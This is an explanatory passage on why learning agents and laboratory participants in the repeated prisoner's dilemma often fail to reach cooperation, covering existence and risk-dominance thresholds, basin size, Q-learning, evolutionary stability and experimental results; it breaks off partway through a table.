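# Why learning agents often miss a cooperative equilibrium: risk dominance, basin size and the evidence

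## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents that learn to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Social scientists use the game as a simple model of situations where individual incentives work against joint gain, such as two firms deciding whether to undercut each other's prices. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become rational, because defecting now may reduce a player's later earnings. Game theorists worked out decades ago the conditions under which repetition makes cooperation possible. Whether players who have to learn the game will cooperate is a separate question, which economists have studied with people in laboratories and, more recently, with learning programs.

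### A single round

Four payoffs define the game. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Economists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

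Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had New York University undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, where R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had learning programs play with the same payoffs, which makes this game convenient for comparing the programs with the students.

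| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R each (32, 40 or 48) | 12 for you, 50 for the other |
| **You defect** | 50 for you, 12 for the other | 25 each |

Defecting earns 18, 10 or 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator, depending on R, and 13 points more against a defector. In a single round, two players who care only about points will therefore both defect.

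### Repetition with a random end

Repetition does not help players cooperate if both know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds to affect, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore end the game at random, continuing after each round with a fixed probability δ that all the players know. Roth and Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, and economists call one complete game of this kind a supergame. In their laboratory sessions with δ = 0.95, Kasberger and colleagues told participants to imagine a twenty-sided die that stops the game only when it lands on 20. The expected length is 1/(1−δ) rounds, which is two at δ = 0.5, four at δ = 0.75 and twenty at δ = 0.95.

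The same δ serves as the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. The next round happens with probability δ and the one after it with probability δ², so a player who cares about expected points multiplies the payoffs from those rounds by δ and δ². Earning R in every round is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1−δ).

### Four standard strategies

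A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that specifies a move after every possible history of play. Four simple strategies appear in nearly all the work on the subject, and a player can follow each of them by remembering only the last round.

| Last round (you, other) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
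| You cooperated, other defected | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| You defected, other cooperated | defect | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Both defected | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

The last three all open with cooperation and play identically against each other until someone defects. Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects by accident. If both use grim trigger, they defect from the next round on. If both use tit-for-tat, they alternate, with each player in turn taking 50 while the other gets 12. If both use win-stay-lose-shift, they both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. These differences matter a lot for learning programs, which routinely make random moves.

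### When a cooperative equilibrium exists

A cooperative equilibrium is a pair of strategies that yields mutual cooperation and from which neither player gains by deviating after any history. To find out when one exists, suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1−δ). Defecting now brings T once, after which the other player defects for good and the best reply is to do likewise, for P in every later round. That path is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation holds up if

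R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The right-hand side is the existence threshold, δ_SPE. With T = 50 and P = 25, it is 18/25 = 0.72 when R = 32, 10/25 = 0.40 when R = 40, and 2/25 = 0.08 when R = 48. At R = 32 and δ = 0.75, cooperating is only slightly better than defecting, at 128 points against 125. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 64 points and defecting 75, so cooperation fails.

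In their survey of the experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out that grim trigger carries the strongest possible punishment, which makes it a useful test of whether cooperation can be sustained. A player can always secure at least P per round by defecting, so no punishment can force a player below that, and grim trigger immediately and permanently reduces a deviator to P. If grim trigger does not deter defection, no other strategy will. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

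The more forgiving strategies are harder to sustain. Against win-stay-lose-shift, a defector collects T, then gets P for one round before mutual cooperation resumes. Deterring this takes R + δR ≥ T + δP, or δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P). The minimum δ is about 0.09 at R = 48 and 0.67 at R = 40, but 18/7 at R = 32, which no discount factor can reach. (Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. It is not one with their payoffs, because a deviator gets 73.75 discounted points over two rounds and a cooperator gets 62.4.) Under tit-for-tat, a player deciding whether to start defecting and a player deciding whether to punish a defection face the same choice, between steady cooperation and taking turns defecting. The strategy requires the first player to prefer cooperation and the second to prefer taking turns, so a pair playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium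 in the strict sense only at the one value of δ where the two options are worth the same.

The existence threshold does not depend on S, the sucker's payoff, because the calculation assumes that the other player will start by cooperating. A player who doubts this risks losing 13 points by cooperating in the first round. Risk dominance and basin size, the criteria that economists later applied to the problem, take that doubt into account.

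### Why existence predicts little

Always defect is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor. If the other player will defect whatever happens, a player who cooperates in any round loses 13 points and doesn't change the other player's later moves. Raising δ past the threshold adds cooperative equilibria without removing any existing ones.

Repetition adds many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for players who discount the future and who must find it worthwhile to carry out their own punishments. With two players, the result needs no further conditions. In the game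 above, a player can guarantee 25. With R = 40 and enough patience, two players could each average 26, 33 or 40 in equilibrium, or split the gains unevenly.

Players can be "patient enough" without being very patient. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, permanent defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below one half. When δ reaches one half, many others appear at once, including mutual cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested each of their three rewards at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, and calculated that equilibria already cover the theorem's whole range of payoffs in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, R = 32 with δ = 0.5, defection is the only equilibrium.

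This is little help to someone trying to forecast behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves complained in 1993, in a passage that Dal Bó and Fréchette quote in their survey, that "the theory does not make sharp predictions." Researchers have often dealt with this by assuming that players will reach an equilibrium that is best for them jointly. The equilibrium conditions do not support that assumption, and the laboratory evidence has gone against it.

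### How a Q-learner works

The calculations so far assume that players know the payoffs and can reason about strategy. A Q-learner is a program without that knowledge or ability. It keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run payoff in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Economists began studying Q-learners largely because of pricing software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose them for their simulated markets partly because a few parameters with a clear economic meaning describe them completely, and partly because more powerful game-playing systems share the same basic design.

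In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the situation, or state, is normally the pair of moves from the last round. That gives four states and two actions, hence a table of eight numbers. Write Q(s, a) for the entry that belongs to action a in state s. After each round the program changes one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1−α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

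Here π is the payoff the program just received, s′ is the state the two moves led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the higher of the two entries for that state. The discount factor δ is the same as before, but for a program it is only a weight in the formula, and the game need never stop. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The other seven entries do not change.

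A program that always took the action with the higher entry might never learn what the other action yields, so it also has to explore. Usually, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise follows its table. Kasberger and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), where t counts rounds, with β = 5.21 × 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.15 as their baseline. The program then acts at random half the time after about 1,300 rounds and one time in a hundred after about 8,800. Over the whole run, it should reach each entry about 20 times through random choices alone.

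Take R = 40 and δ = 0.75, well above the existence threshold of 0.40, and two learners that have been defecting on each other for a long time. Each one's entry for defecting after mutual defection has settled at 100, which is 25/(1−0.75). Let the entry for cooperating after mutual defection be 90, and suppose the best entry in every other state is also 100. Now one learner explores and cooperates while the other defects. It receives 12, and the entry becomes

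0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.75 × 100) = 76.5 + 13.05 = 89.55.

The experiment has slightly lowered the program's estimate of the value of cooperating. If the other learner had cooperated in the same round, the payoff would have been 40 and the new entry 93.75, still below 100. With the rest of the table held fixed, the two learners would have to cooperate together four times in that state, with no failed attempts in between, before the program preferred cooperation there.

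### What it means for a Q-learner to converge

A table defines a strategy by giving the learner's preferred action in each of the four states. There are sixteen possible strategies, including the four described above. The learners' behavior can also depend on their current state. Two learners with grim-trigger tables will cooperate indefinitely if both cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defect indefinitely. Kasberger and colleagues therefore count a grim-trigger table as always defect if it has settled in any state other than mutual cooperation.

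In most of this literature, convergence means that the learners' preferred actions have stopped changing. A single Q-learner in an environment with fixed rules is mathematically guaranteed to end with the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state while exploration gradually fades. This guarantee doesn't extend to two Q-learners facing each other, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it learns and explores. Calvano and colleagues explain that such a pair is not guaranteed to settle down, or to reach an equilibrium if it does, so researchers can only run the programs and check afterwards. Kasberger and colleagues stop a run once neither program has changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most, and then measure cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds.

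These results all depend on exploration dying away. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, hold the exploration rate ε constant, arguing that programs in real markets have to keep adapting. Their learners keep drifting from one pair of strategies to another, so the natural measure is the share of time they spend cooperating. With a memory of one round, only three strategies can form an equilibrium in which both learners play the same one. Always defect does so at every setting, while grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift do so only at some. Only win-stay-lose-shift gives lasting cooperation while exploration continues, because a single random defection ends cooperation under grim trigger.

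At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, two learners whose tables encode win-stay-lose-shift would keep earning 40 a round, and their entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation would settle at 160. Two learners whose tables encode always defect would keep earning 25 a round, and their entry for defecting after mutual defection would settle at 100. Once exploration has faded, further updates don't change either pair's preferred actions. Both outcomes are equilibria, which leaves open which one learners reach.

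## How theory ranks the equilibria by risk

Which equilibrium players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, few players can be sure whether the other will cooperate. Economists use the term "strategic uncertainty" for this doubt about the other player's strategy, and they have several ways to rank equilibria by how robust they are to it.

### Risk dominance in a one-shot game

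John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. The concept is easiest to see in a stag hunt, a one-round game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) uses a version found in many textbooks. The table shows your payoffs, and the other hunter's are symmetric.

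| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 8 | 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 9p on average and hunting hare is worth 8p + 7(1−p). Hunting stag is better only when p is above 7/8.

Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one whose action is the better reply when the other player is equally likely to play either action. At p = 1/2, hunting hare has an expected payoff of 7.5 and hunting stag 4.5, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one where a player loses more by being the only one to switch. That player loses 7 in the hare equilibrium and 1 in the stag equilibrium.

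The stag equilibrium still pays both hunters more, which game theorists call payoff dominance. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance, but Harsanyi reversed that order in 1995. The order matters a great deal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection. Blonski and Spagnolo point out that the 1988 theory would therefore select cooperation whenever it is an equilibrium, however badly a lone cooperator fares. Economists who study repeated games have kept risk dominance but dropped the rule that payoff dominance comes first.

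### The repeated game as a stag hunt

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so applying the idea takes a simplification. Suppose that each player chooses, before the first round, between grim trigger and always defect, and follows that choice for the whole supergame. The total discounted payoffs are then:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | R/(1−δ) | S + δP/(1−δ) |
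| **You always defect** | T + δP/(1−δ) | P/(1−δ) |

With T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the top row is 160 and 87 and the bottom row is 125 and 100. This is a stag hunt. Each strategy is the better reply to itself, grim trigger by 35 points and always defect by 13.

In general, a player who meets grim trigger gains (R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P) by playing it too instead of always defecting. The first term is the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection in every round, and T−P is the one-time gain from exploiting the other player, which the cooperator gives up. A player who meets always defect loses P−S by trying grim trigger, but only once, because grim trigger defects from the second round on.

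Let p be the probability that the other player uses grim trigger. The two strategies are equally good when

p · [(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P)] = (1−p) · (P−S).

Solving for p gives the basin size of always defect:

sizeBAD = (P−S) / [(P−S) + (R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P)].

In the example, sizeBAD is 13/(13+35), or 0.27. A player who thinks the other is at least 27% likely to play grim trigger should play it too, and a more pessimistic player should always defect. When no cooperative equilibrium exists, the formula can give meaningless values, such as 6.5 at R = 32 and δ = 0.5. Researchers then set sizeBAD to 1, since always defecting is better whatever the player believes.

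### From possible to likely

Grim trigger risk-dominates always defect when sizeBAD is below 1/2, which means that the possible gain exceeds the possible loss:

(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P) > P−S.

Moving T−P to the right-hand side gives (R−P)/(1−δ) > T−S, and solving for δ gives the risk-dominance threshold:

δ_RD = (T−R+P−S)/(T−S).

Its relation to the existence threshold is clearer if both are written in another form:

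δ_SPE = 1 − (R−P)/(T−P)

δ_RD = 1 − (R−P)/(T−S).

The formulas differ only in the last term, which is P for δ_SPE and S for δ_RD. Since S is below P in every prisoner's dilemma, δ_RD is higher than δ_SPE.

Both thresholds belong to a single family, which Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives for any belief p. Grim trigger is the better choice when

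δ ≥ 1 − (R−P) / [(T−P) + (P−S)(1−p)/p].

When the player is certain of meeting grim trigger (p = 1), the required δ is the existence threshold. At p = 0.5, it is the risk-dominance threshold. For R = 40, the required δ rises from 0.40 at p = 1 to 0.43 at p = 0.9 and 0.61 at p = 0.5. Andres suggests a p of about 0.9 for players who can talk to each other before the game.

All three criteria therefore depend on sizeBAD. A cooperative equilibrium that survives some doubt about whether the other player will cooperate exists when sizeBAD is below 1, and it is also risk-dominant when sizeBAD is below 1/2. Basin size varies continuously, so it can rank games that fall on the same side of both thresholds. The table gives the values for the three rewards Dal Bó and Fréchette used, at their two discount factors and two higher ones.

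| R | δ_SPE | δ_RD | sizeBAD at δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At R = 32 and δ = 0.75, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be more than 81% confident that the other will cooperate before trying it is worthwhile. The required confidence is nearly as high at R = 40 and δ = 0.5. Both games are useful for telling the criteria apart because cooperation is an equilibrium but risk dominance favours defection. At δ = 0.95, where Kasberger and colleagues ran their programs, cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk dominant at all three rewards. If learners defected there, both thresholds would have failed as predictors.

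Basin size also ranks games differently from a simpler measure, the distance between δ and the existence threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare a game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 to one with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Cooperation is riskier in the first game by basin size (sizeBAD is 0.38, against 0.27 in the second), even though δ is further above the threshold (by 0.42, against 0.35). The first game has a higher reward, but it is expected to last only two rounds, so there is less time to earn back the 13 points lost if the other player defects.

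### The sucker's payoff as a test

Changing only S, the sucker's payoff, separates the criteria most clearly. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75 as before, lowering S changes two of the three measures. The existence threshold stays at 0.40 because it does not depend on S.

| S | δ_SPE | δ_RD | sizeBAD at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
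| −10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Cooperation stops being risk-dominant once S falls below −10, although the cooperative equilibrium itself does not change. Players should cooperate less as S falls if risk matters, whereas they would cooperate equally often in all five games if only the equilibrium's existence mattered. δ_RD approaches the existence threshold as S rises towards P, and it approaches 1 as S falls without limit.

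For the same reason, the choice of criterion matters outside the laboratory. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2001), an early version of the 2015 article, reports that non-cooperation risk-dominates the cooperative equilibria over a significant part of the range where those equilibria exist. One of its examples is collusion between two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. An economist who relied on the existence threshold might wrongly infer that such firms will collude just because they can.

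### Deriving the threshold from axioms

The comparison of grim trigger with always defect is one route to δ_RD. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same threshold without choosing two strategies. They set out properties that a reasonable criterion for cooperation ought to have and proved that only one criterion has them all. (They also tested it successfully in the laboratory.) Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, summarises the axioms roughly as follows:

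- Rescaling all the payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing.
- If players cooperate at one discount factor, they also cooperate at any higher one.
- Cooperation disappears as S falls without limit.
- Whether players cooperate depends on a sum of separate terms for R−P, T−R and P−S.
- T−R and P−S have the same weight in that sum.

The result depends heavily on the last axiom, which gives equal weight to T−R and P−S. T−R is what a player gives up this round by cooperating with a cooperator, and P−S is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector. Weighting them equally is much like assuming that the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, as risk dominance does. Someone who thinks people fear being exploited more than they are tempted to exploit others has reason to reject the axiom.

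The weight on R−P is easy to find if the criterion also has to match the existence threshold when S equals P, where a lone cooperator loses nothing. It must then be δ/(1−δ), and players cooperate when

(T−R) + (P−S) ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] · (R−P).

Rearranging this gives δ ≥ δ_RD. The existence condition is the same inequality without the P−S term. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, cooperation easily meets the full condition, since 23 ≤ 45. With R = 32 and the same δ, it fails because 31 > 21.

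Breitmoser objects that the axioms concern the payoffs of a single round and give little insight into which strategies players use. He found that the same threshold has a strategic meaning, as the lowest discount factor at which a cooperative equilibrium he calls Semi-Grim exists. In this equilibrium players randomise, cooperating with high probability after mutual cooperation, with low probability after mutual defection, and with the same intermediate probability after any round in which only one of them cooperated.

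The reason the thresholds coincide takes only a little algebra. Call the three probabilities h, l and m, for high, low and intermediate. A player randomises willingly only if cooperating and defecting are worth the same. Now compare a player who defects against a cooperator with one who cooperates against a defector. They earn T and S this round, and since exactly one player cooperated in both cases, they face the same future. Meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is therefore worth T−S in total. Defecting against a cooperator brings T−R now and lowers the other's chance of cooperating next round from h to m. Defecting against a defector brings P−S now and lowers that chance from m to l. For the player to be indifferent,

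T−R = δ(T−S)(h−m) and P−S = δ(T−S)(m−l).

Adding the two conditions gives (T−R) + (P−S) = δ(T−S)(h−l). Since h−l cannot exceed 1, δ must be at least (T−R+P−S)/(T−S), which is δ_RD. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.14 satisfy both conditions.

On this account, S matters because players who randomise will sometimes cooperate alone, even in equilibrium. The result also makes it harder to separate whether cooperation is possible from whether it is likely, because a threshold that economists introduced to measure risk also determines whether a more restricted class of equilibria exists.

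### Is the choice of two strategies arbitrary?

Players can use strategies other than grim trigger and always defect, so sizeBAD could be an accident of the pair that economists chose to compare. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory doesn't solve this problem. For games with more than two strategies, they defined risk dominance by the "tracing procedure", which follows a continuous path from the players' initial beliefs to an equilibrium. Blonski and Spagnolo explain that the procedure requires equilibria to be isolated from one another. The equilibria of an infinitely repeated game are not isolated, so the path may not be unique or even defined.

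Blonski and Spagnolo reply that neither strategy is an arbitrary pick. Always defecting is the uniquely safe equilibrium. Grim trigger is the least risky way of trying to cooperate, because it earns as much as any other cooperative strategy against a cooperator and loses the least against a defector. If any cooperative strategy risk-dominates always defect, grim trigger does. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, add that its mismatch with a defector is over after one round. (They also extend the measure to groups of more than two.)

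Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves all four payoffs in the matrix unchanged. Like grim trigger, tit-for-tat always cooperates with a cooperator, and against always-defect it loses 13 points once and then defects.

If grim trigger fails the risk-dominance test, every other cooperative strategy fails too, but some, such as win-stay-lose-shift, may still fail when grim trigger passes. Against always defect, win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation every second round and loses 13 points each time. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, its expected loss is 29.7 points, compared with 13 for grim trigger, and its gain over always defect against a player like itself is only 2.9 points, compared with 35. A player choosing between win-stay-lose-shift and always defect would therefore cooperate only if at least 91% confident that the other player will use win-stay-lose-shift, whereas grim trigger requires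 27%. At this reward, the required confidence for win-stay-lose-shift never falls below 72%, however patient the player is. At R = 48 and δ = 0.75, it is 46%. This matters for Q-learners because Meylahn and Schäfer showed that win-stay-lose-shift is the strategy that keeps them cooperating while they continue to explore.

### Populations that keep making mistakes

A separate line of theory arrives at risk dominance without assuming that players hold beliefs. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread, while a few individuals switch strategy at random in every period. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as these random switches, or mutations, become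 extremely rare. Kandori and colleagues proved that in symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

The argument depends on how many mutations it takes to move a population from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose 100 players choose between grim trigger and always defect, with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. If everyone is defecting, about 27 players have to switch at once before grim trigger becomes the better strategy and spreads by itself, whereas if everyone is playing grim trigger, about 73 have to switch before always defect does. When mutations are rare, 73 simultaneous ones are so much less likely than 27 that the population spends almost all its time cooperating. This process selects the equilibrium with the larger basin, which is also the risk-dominant one.

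The long run in this argument can be extremely long. If each of 100 players has a 1% chance per period of mutating to grim trigger, the chance that 27 do so in the same period is about one in 10³⁰. A population that starts by defecting would therefore keep defecting for any practical length of time. This makes stochastic stability better suited to ranking equilibria than to forecasting what a given group will do.

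Allowing more strategies can overturn the ranking. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) lets players choose among finite automata, simple machines that move between internal states and take an action in each. Always defect needs only one state, while grim trigger needs two, one for cooperating and one for punishing. The players prefer the machine with the higher average payoff over the infinite game and, if two machines earn the same, the one with fewer states. Under these assumptions, always defect is the only stochastically stable machine.

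Suppose that everyone plays grim trigger. The punishing state is never used, so a one-state machine that always cooperates earns just as much and is simpler. Players switch to it, and once enough of them have, always defect becomes the best reply. No machine is simpler than always defect, and no other one-state machine does as well against it, so the population stays there. Bergin and Lipman had shown that the outcome of such models can depend on how mutation rates are specified, but this result avoids that criticism because the population reaches universal defection even without mutations.

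Volij's players are infinitely patient. In that case sizeBAD shrinks to zero and risk dominance favours cooperation most strongly, so the two theories predict opposite outcomes. But Volij's result does not depend on infinite patience. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, assumed that players discount the future and lose some payoff for each state their automaton uses, and found that permanent defection is the only stable set containing a pure strategy.

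The result depends on the small advantage of simplicity. Without it, other machines can spread through a population of defectors by chance. One of Volij's examples is a machine that defects until the other player cooperates and then cooperates forever. Against players who always defect, it behaves exactly as they do, but once it is common, a player who opens with cooperation does very well. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) argues more generally that for every equilibrium, some sequence of mutants would destabilise it. If the set of strategies is unlimited, populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

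These models support the risk criteria only for players who are choosing between something like grim trigger and always defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette argue that their data rule out theories in which even very patient people always end up defecting, so a preference for simplicity as strong as the one Volij assumes is a poor description of people. A separate check is needed to see whether learning programs behave as if they were choosing between those two strategies.

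### Three meanings of "basin"

Researchers use the word "basin" for three different things, and it is easy to carry a conclusion from one to another without noticing.

The definition of sizeBAD treats the basin as a set of beliefs. Vespa and colleagues describe it as the interval from 0 to the critical probability, which contains every belief at which always defecting is the better choice. A player holds a fixed belief and compares two expected payoffs once.

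In evolutionary game theory, the basin is a set of population shares. Suppose that a share x of a large population plays grim trigger, the rest always defect, and pairs meet at random. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average:

dx/dt = x(1−x) · [payoff of grim trigger − payoff of always defect].

Suppose a share x of a population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger earns 101.6 on average when x = 0.2, while always defect earns 105, so grim trigger dies out. When x = 0.3, grim trigger earns 108.9 and always defect earns 107.5, so grim trigger takes over. The dividing line, x = 0.27, equals sizeBAD because meeting a random member of this population has the same expected payoff as facing one player who uses grim trigger with probability x.

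The belief basin and the population basin are therefore the same when there are only these two strategies, the population is large and randomly matched, and payoffs are for whole supergames. They can differ if any of these conditions fails. For example, if payoffs are for single rounds, defecting always earns more and takes over whatever the starting mix, even at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, where sizeBAD is only 0.03.

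For learning programs, the basin of attraction for defection is the set of starting points from which they end up defecting. For two Q-learners with a one-round memory, a starting point consists of an initial state and two tables of eight numbers, one for each learner. None of these numbers is a belief about the other player. Each learner adjusts one entry of its table at a time, rather than choosing between grim trigger and always defect for a whole supergame.

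The learning basin can also change with the learning rate or the exploration schedule, whereas sizeBAD depends only on the payoffs and δ. Because exploration is random, two runs from identical tables can end differently, so a starting point may lead to defection only with some probability. Researchers who compute basins for learning rules usually work with simplified versions of the rules that average out this randomness.

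There is still some reason to expect a connection. Tuyls and colleagues showed in 2003 that certain Q-learners approximately follow replicator dynamics. Those learners have no memory of the last round and choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. Schaefer (2023) builds on this result in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, but his programs remember one round and explore at a constant rate, and he says nobody has derived the corresponding result for them. He applies replicator dynamics to the grim trigger matrix anyway, to bring in some dependence on past moves, and tests by simulation whether they predict what the programs do.

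Schaefer pictures the population's share of cooperators as a ball on a hill, with full defection at the foot of one side and full cooperation at the foot of the other. The top of the hill is at sizeBAD, so the ball rolls toward defection if the starting share is below that value and toward cooperation if it is above. The two sides can also differ in height, and Schaefer's alternative index compares those heights. The reasoning is that constant exploration disturbs a learner, so the strength of the pull matters as well as its direction.

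## What people do when cooperation is an equilibrium

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested six games, which cover every case the two thresholds distinguish. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in one game, is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant in two, and is both an equilibrium and risk-dominant in three. Participants played far more supergames than in most earlier experiments, so the results show what people do after learning how others behave.

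### Six games, played dozens of times

The 266 students took part in 18 sessions of 12 to 20 people, three sessions for each game. For about 50 minutes, a computer paired them at random, drawing new pairs after each supergame. Depending on the session, each student played between 23 and 77 supergames, all with the same R and δ. Play was anonymous. Two students often met more than once, so they could have carried a grudge from one supergame to the next. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that this mattered, partly because cooperation fell to the level of one-shot games when no cooperative equilibrium existed.

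The table shows the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a supergame. Choices in later rounds are harder to compare because they depend on the other player's first move.

| R | δ | Cooperation is | sizeBAD | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | an equilibrium only | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | an equilibrium only | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
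| 48 | 0.5 | also risk-dominant | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | also risk-dominant | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | also risk-dominant | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first supergame, δ had little effect on students' choices. At R = 40 they even cooperated more when the game was likely to be shorter. As students gained experience, cooperation rates diverged across the games. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared supergames that began in the first ten rounds of a session with those that began in rounds 111 to 120. Cooperation in the opening round of a supergame fell from 29% to 6% where no cooperative equilibrium exists, and from 31% to 22% where one exists but is not risk-dominant. It rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation is risk-dominant.

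The sessions behind that last average varied widely. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, fewer students cooperated in the last supergame than in the first. Cooperation fell in eight of the 15 sessions with a cooperative equilibrium and rose in the other seven. R = 48 and δ = 0.75 was the only combination at which all three sessions reached high levels of cooperation.

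The population basin roughly accounts for these paths. If students who open with cooperation play something like grim trigger and the others always defect, cooperation should grow when the initial share of cooperators is above sizeBAD and shrink when it is below. This holds in five of the six games. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, 37% cooperated at first, above the required 27%, and cooperation grew. At R = 40 and δ = 0.5, 54% cooperated at first, below the required 72%, and cooperation collapsed. The exception is R = 48 and δ = 0.5, where cooperation started at 57%, well above the required 38%, and still declined. When Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to the students' choices and simulated much longer sessions, cooperation in this game stayed around 40%.

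Basin size also predicted students' opening moves in their last supergame better than either threshold did. Once the statistical model included sizeBAD, adding whether cooperation was an equilibrium or risk-dominant did not improve it. Luck also affected opening moves. Students were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so (by 34 percentage points at R = 40 and δ = 0.75) and, in most of the games, if their previous supergame had been long rather than short.

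### When the two thresholds disagree

T, P and S were the same in all six games, so raising R lowered both thresholds. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo instead varied the temptation and the sucker's payoff, which can move the thresholds in opposite directions. For the six games, Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey reports how many people opened with cooperation in the seventh supergame. The table gives the results at δ = 0.75, with payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0.

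| Game | T | S | δ_SPE | δ_RD | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% |
| B | 2 | −8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0% |
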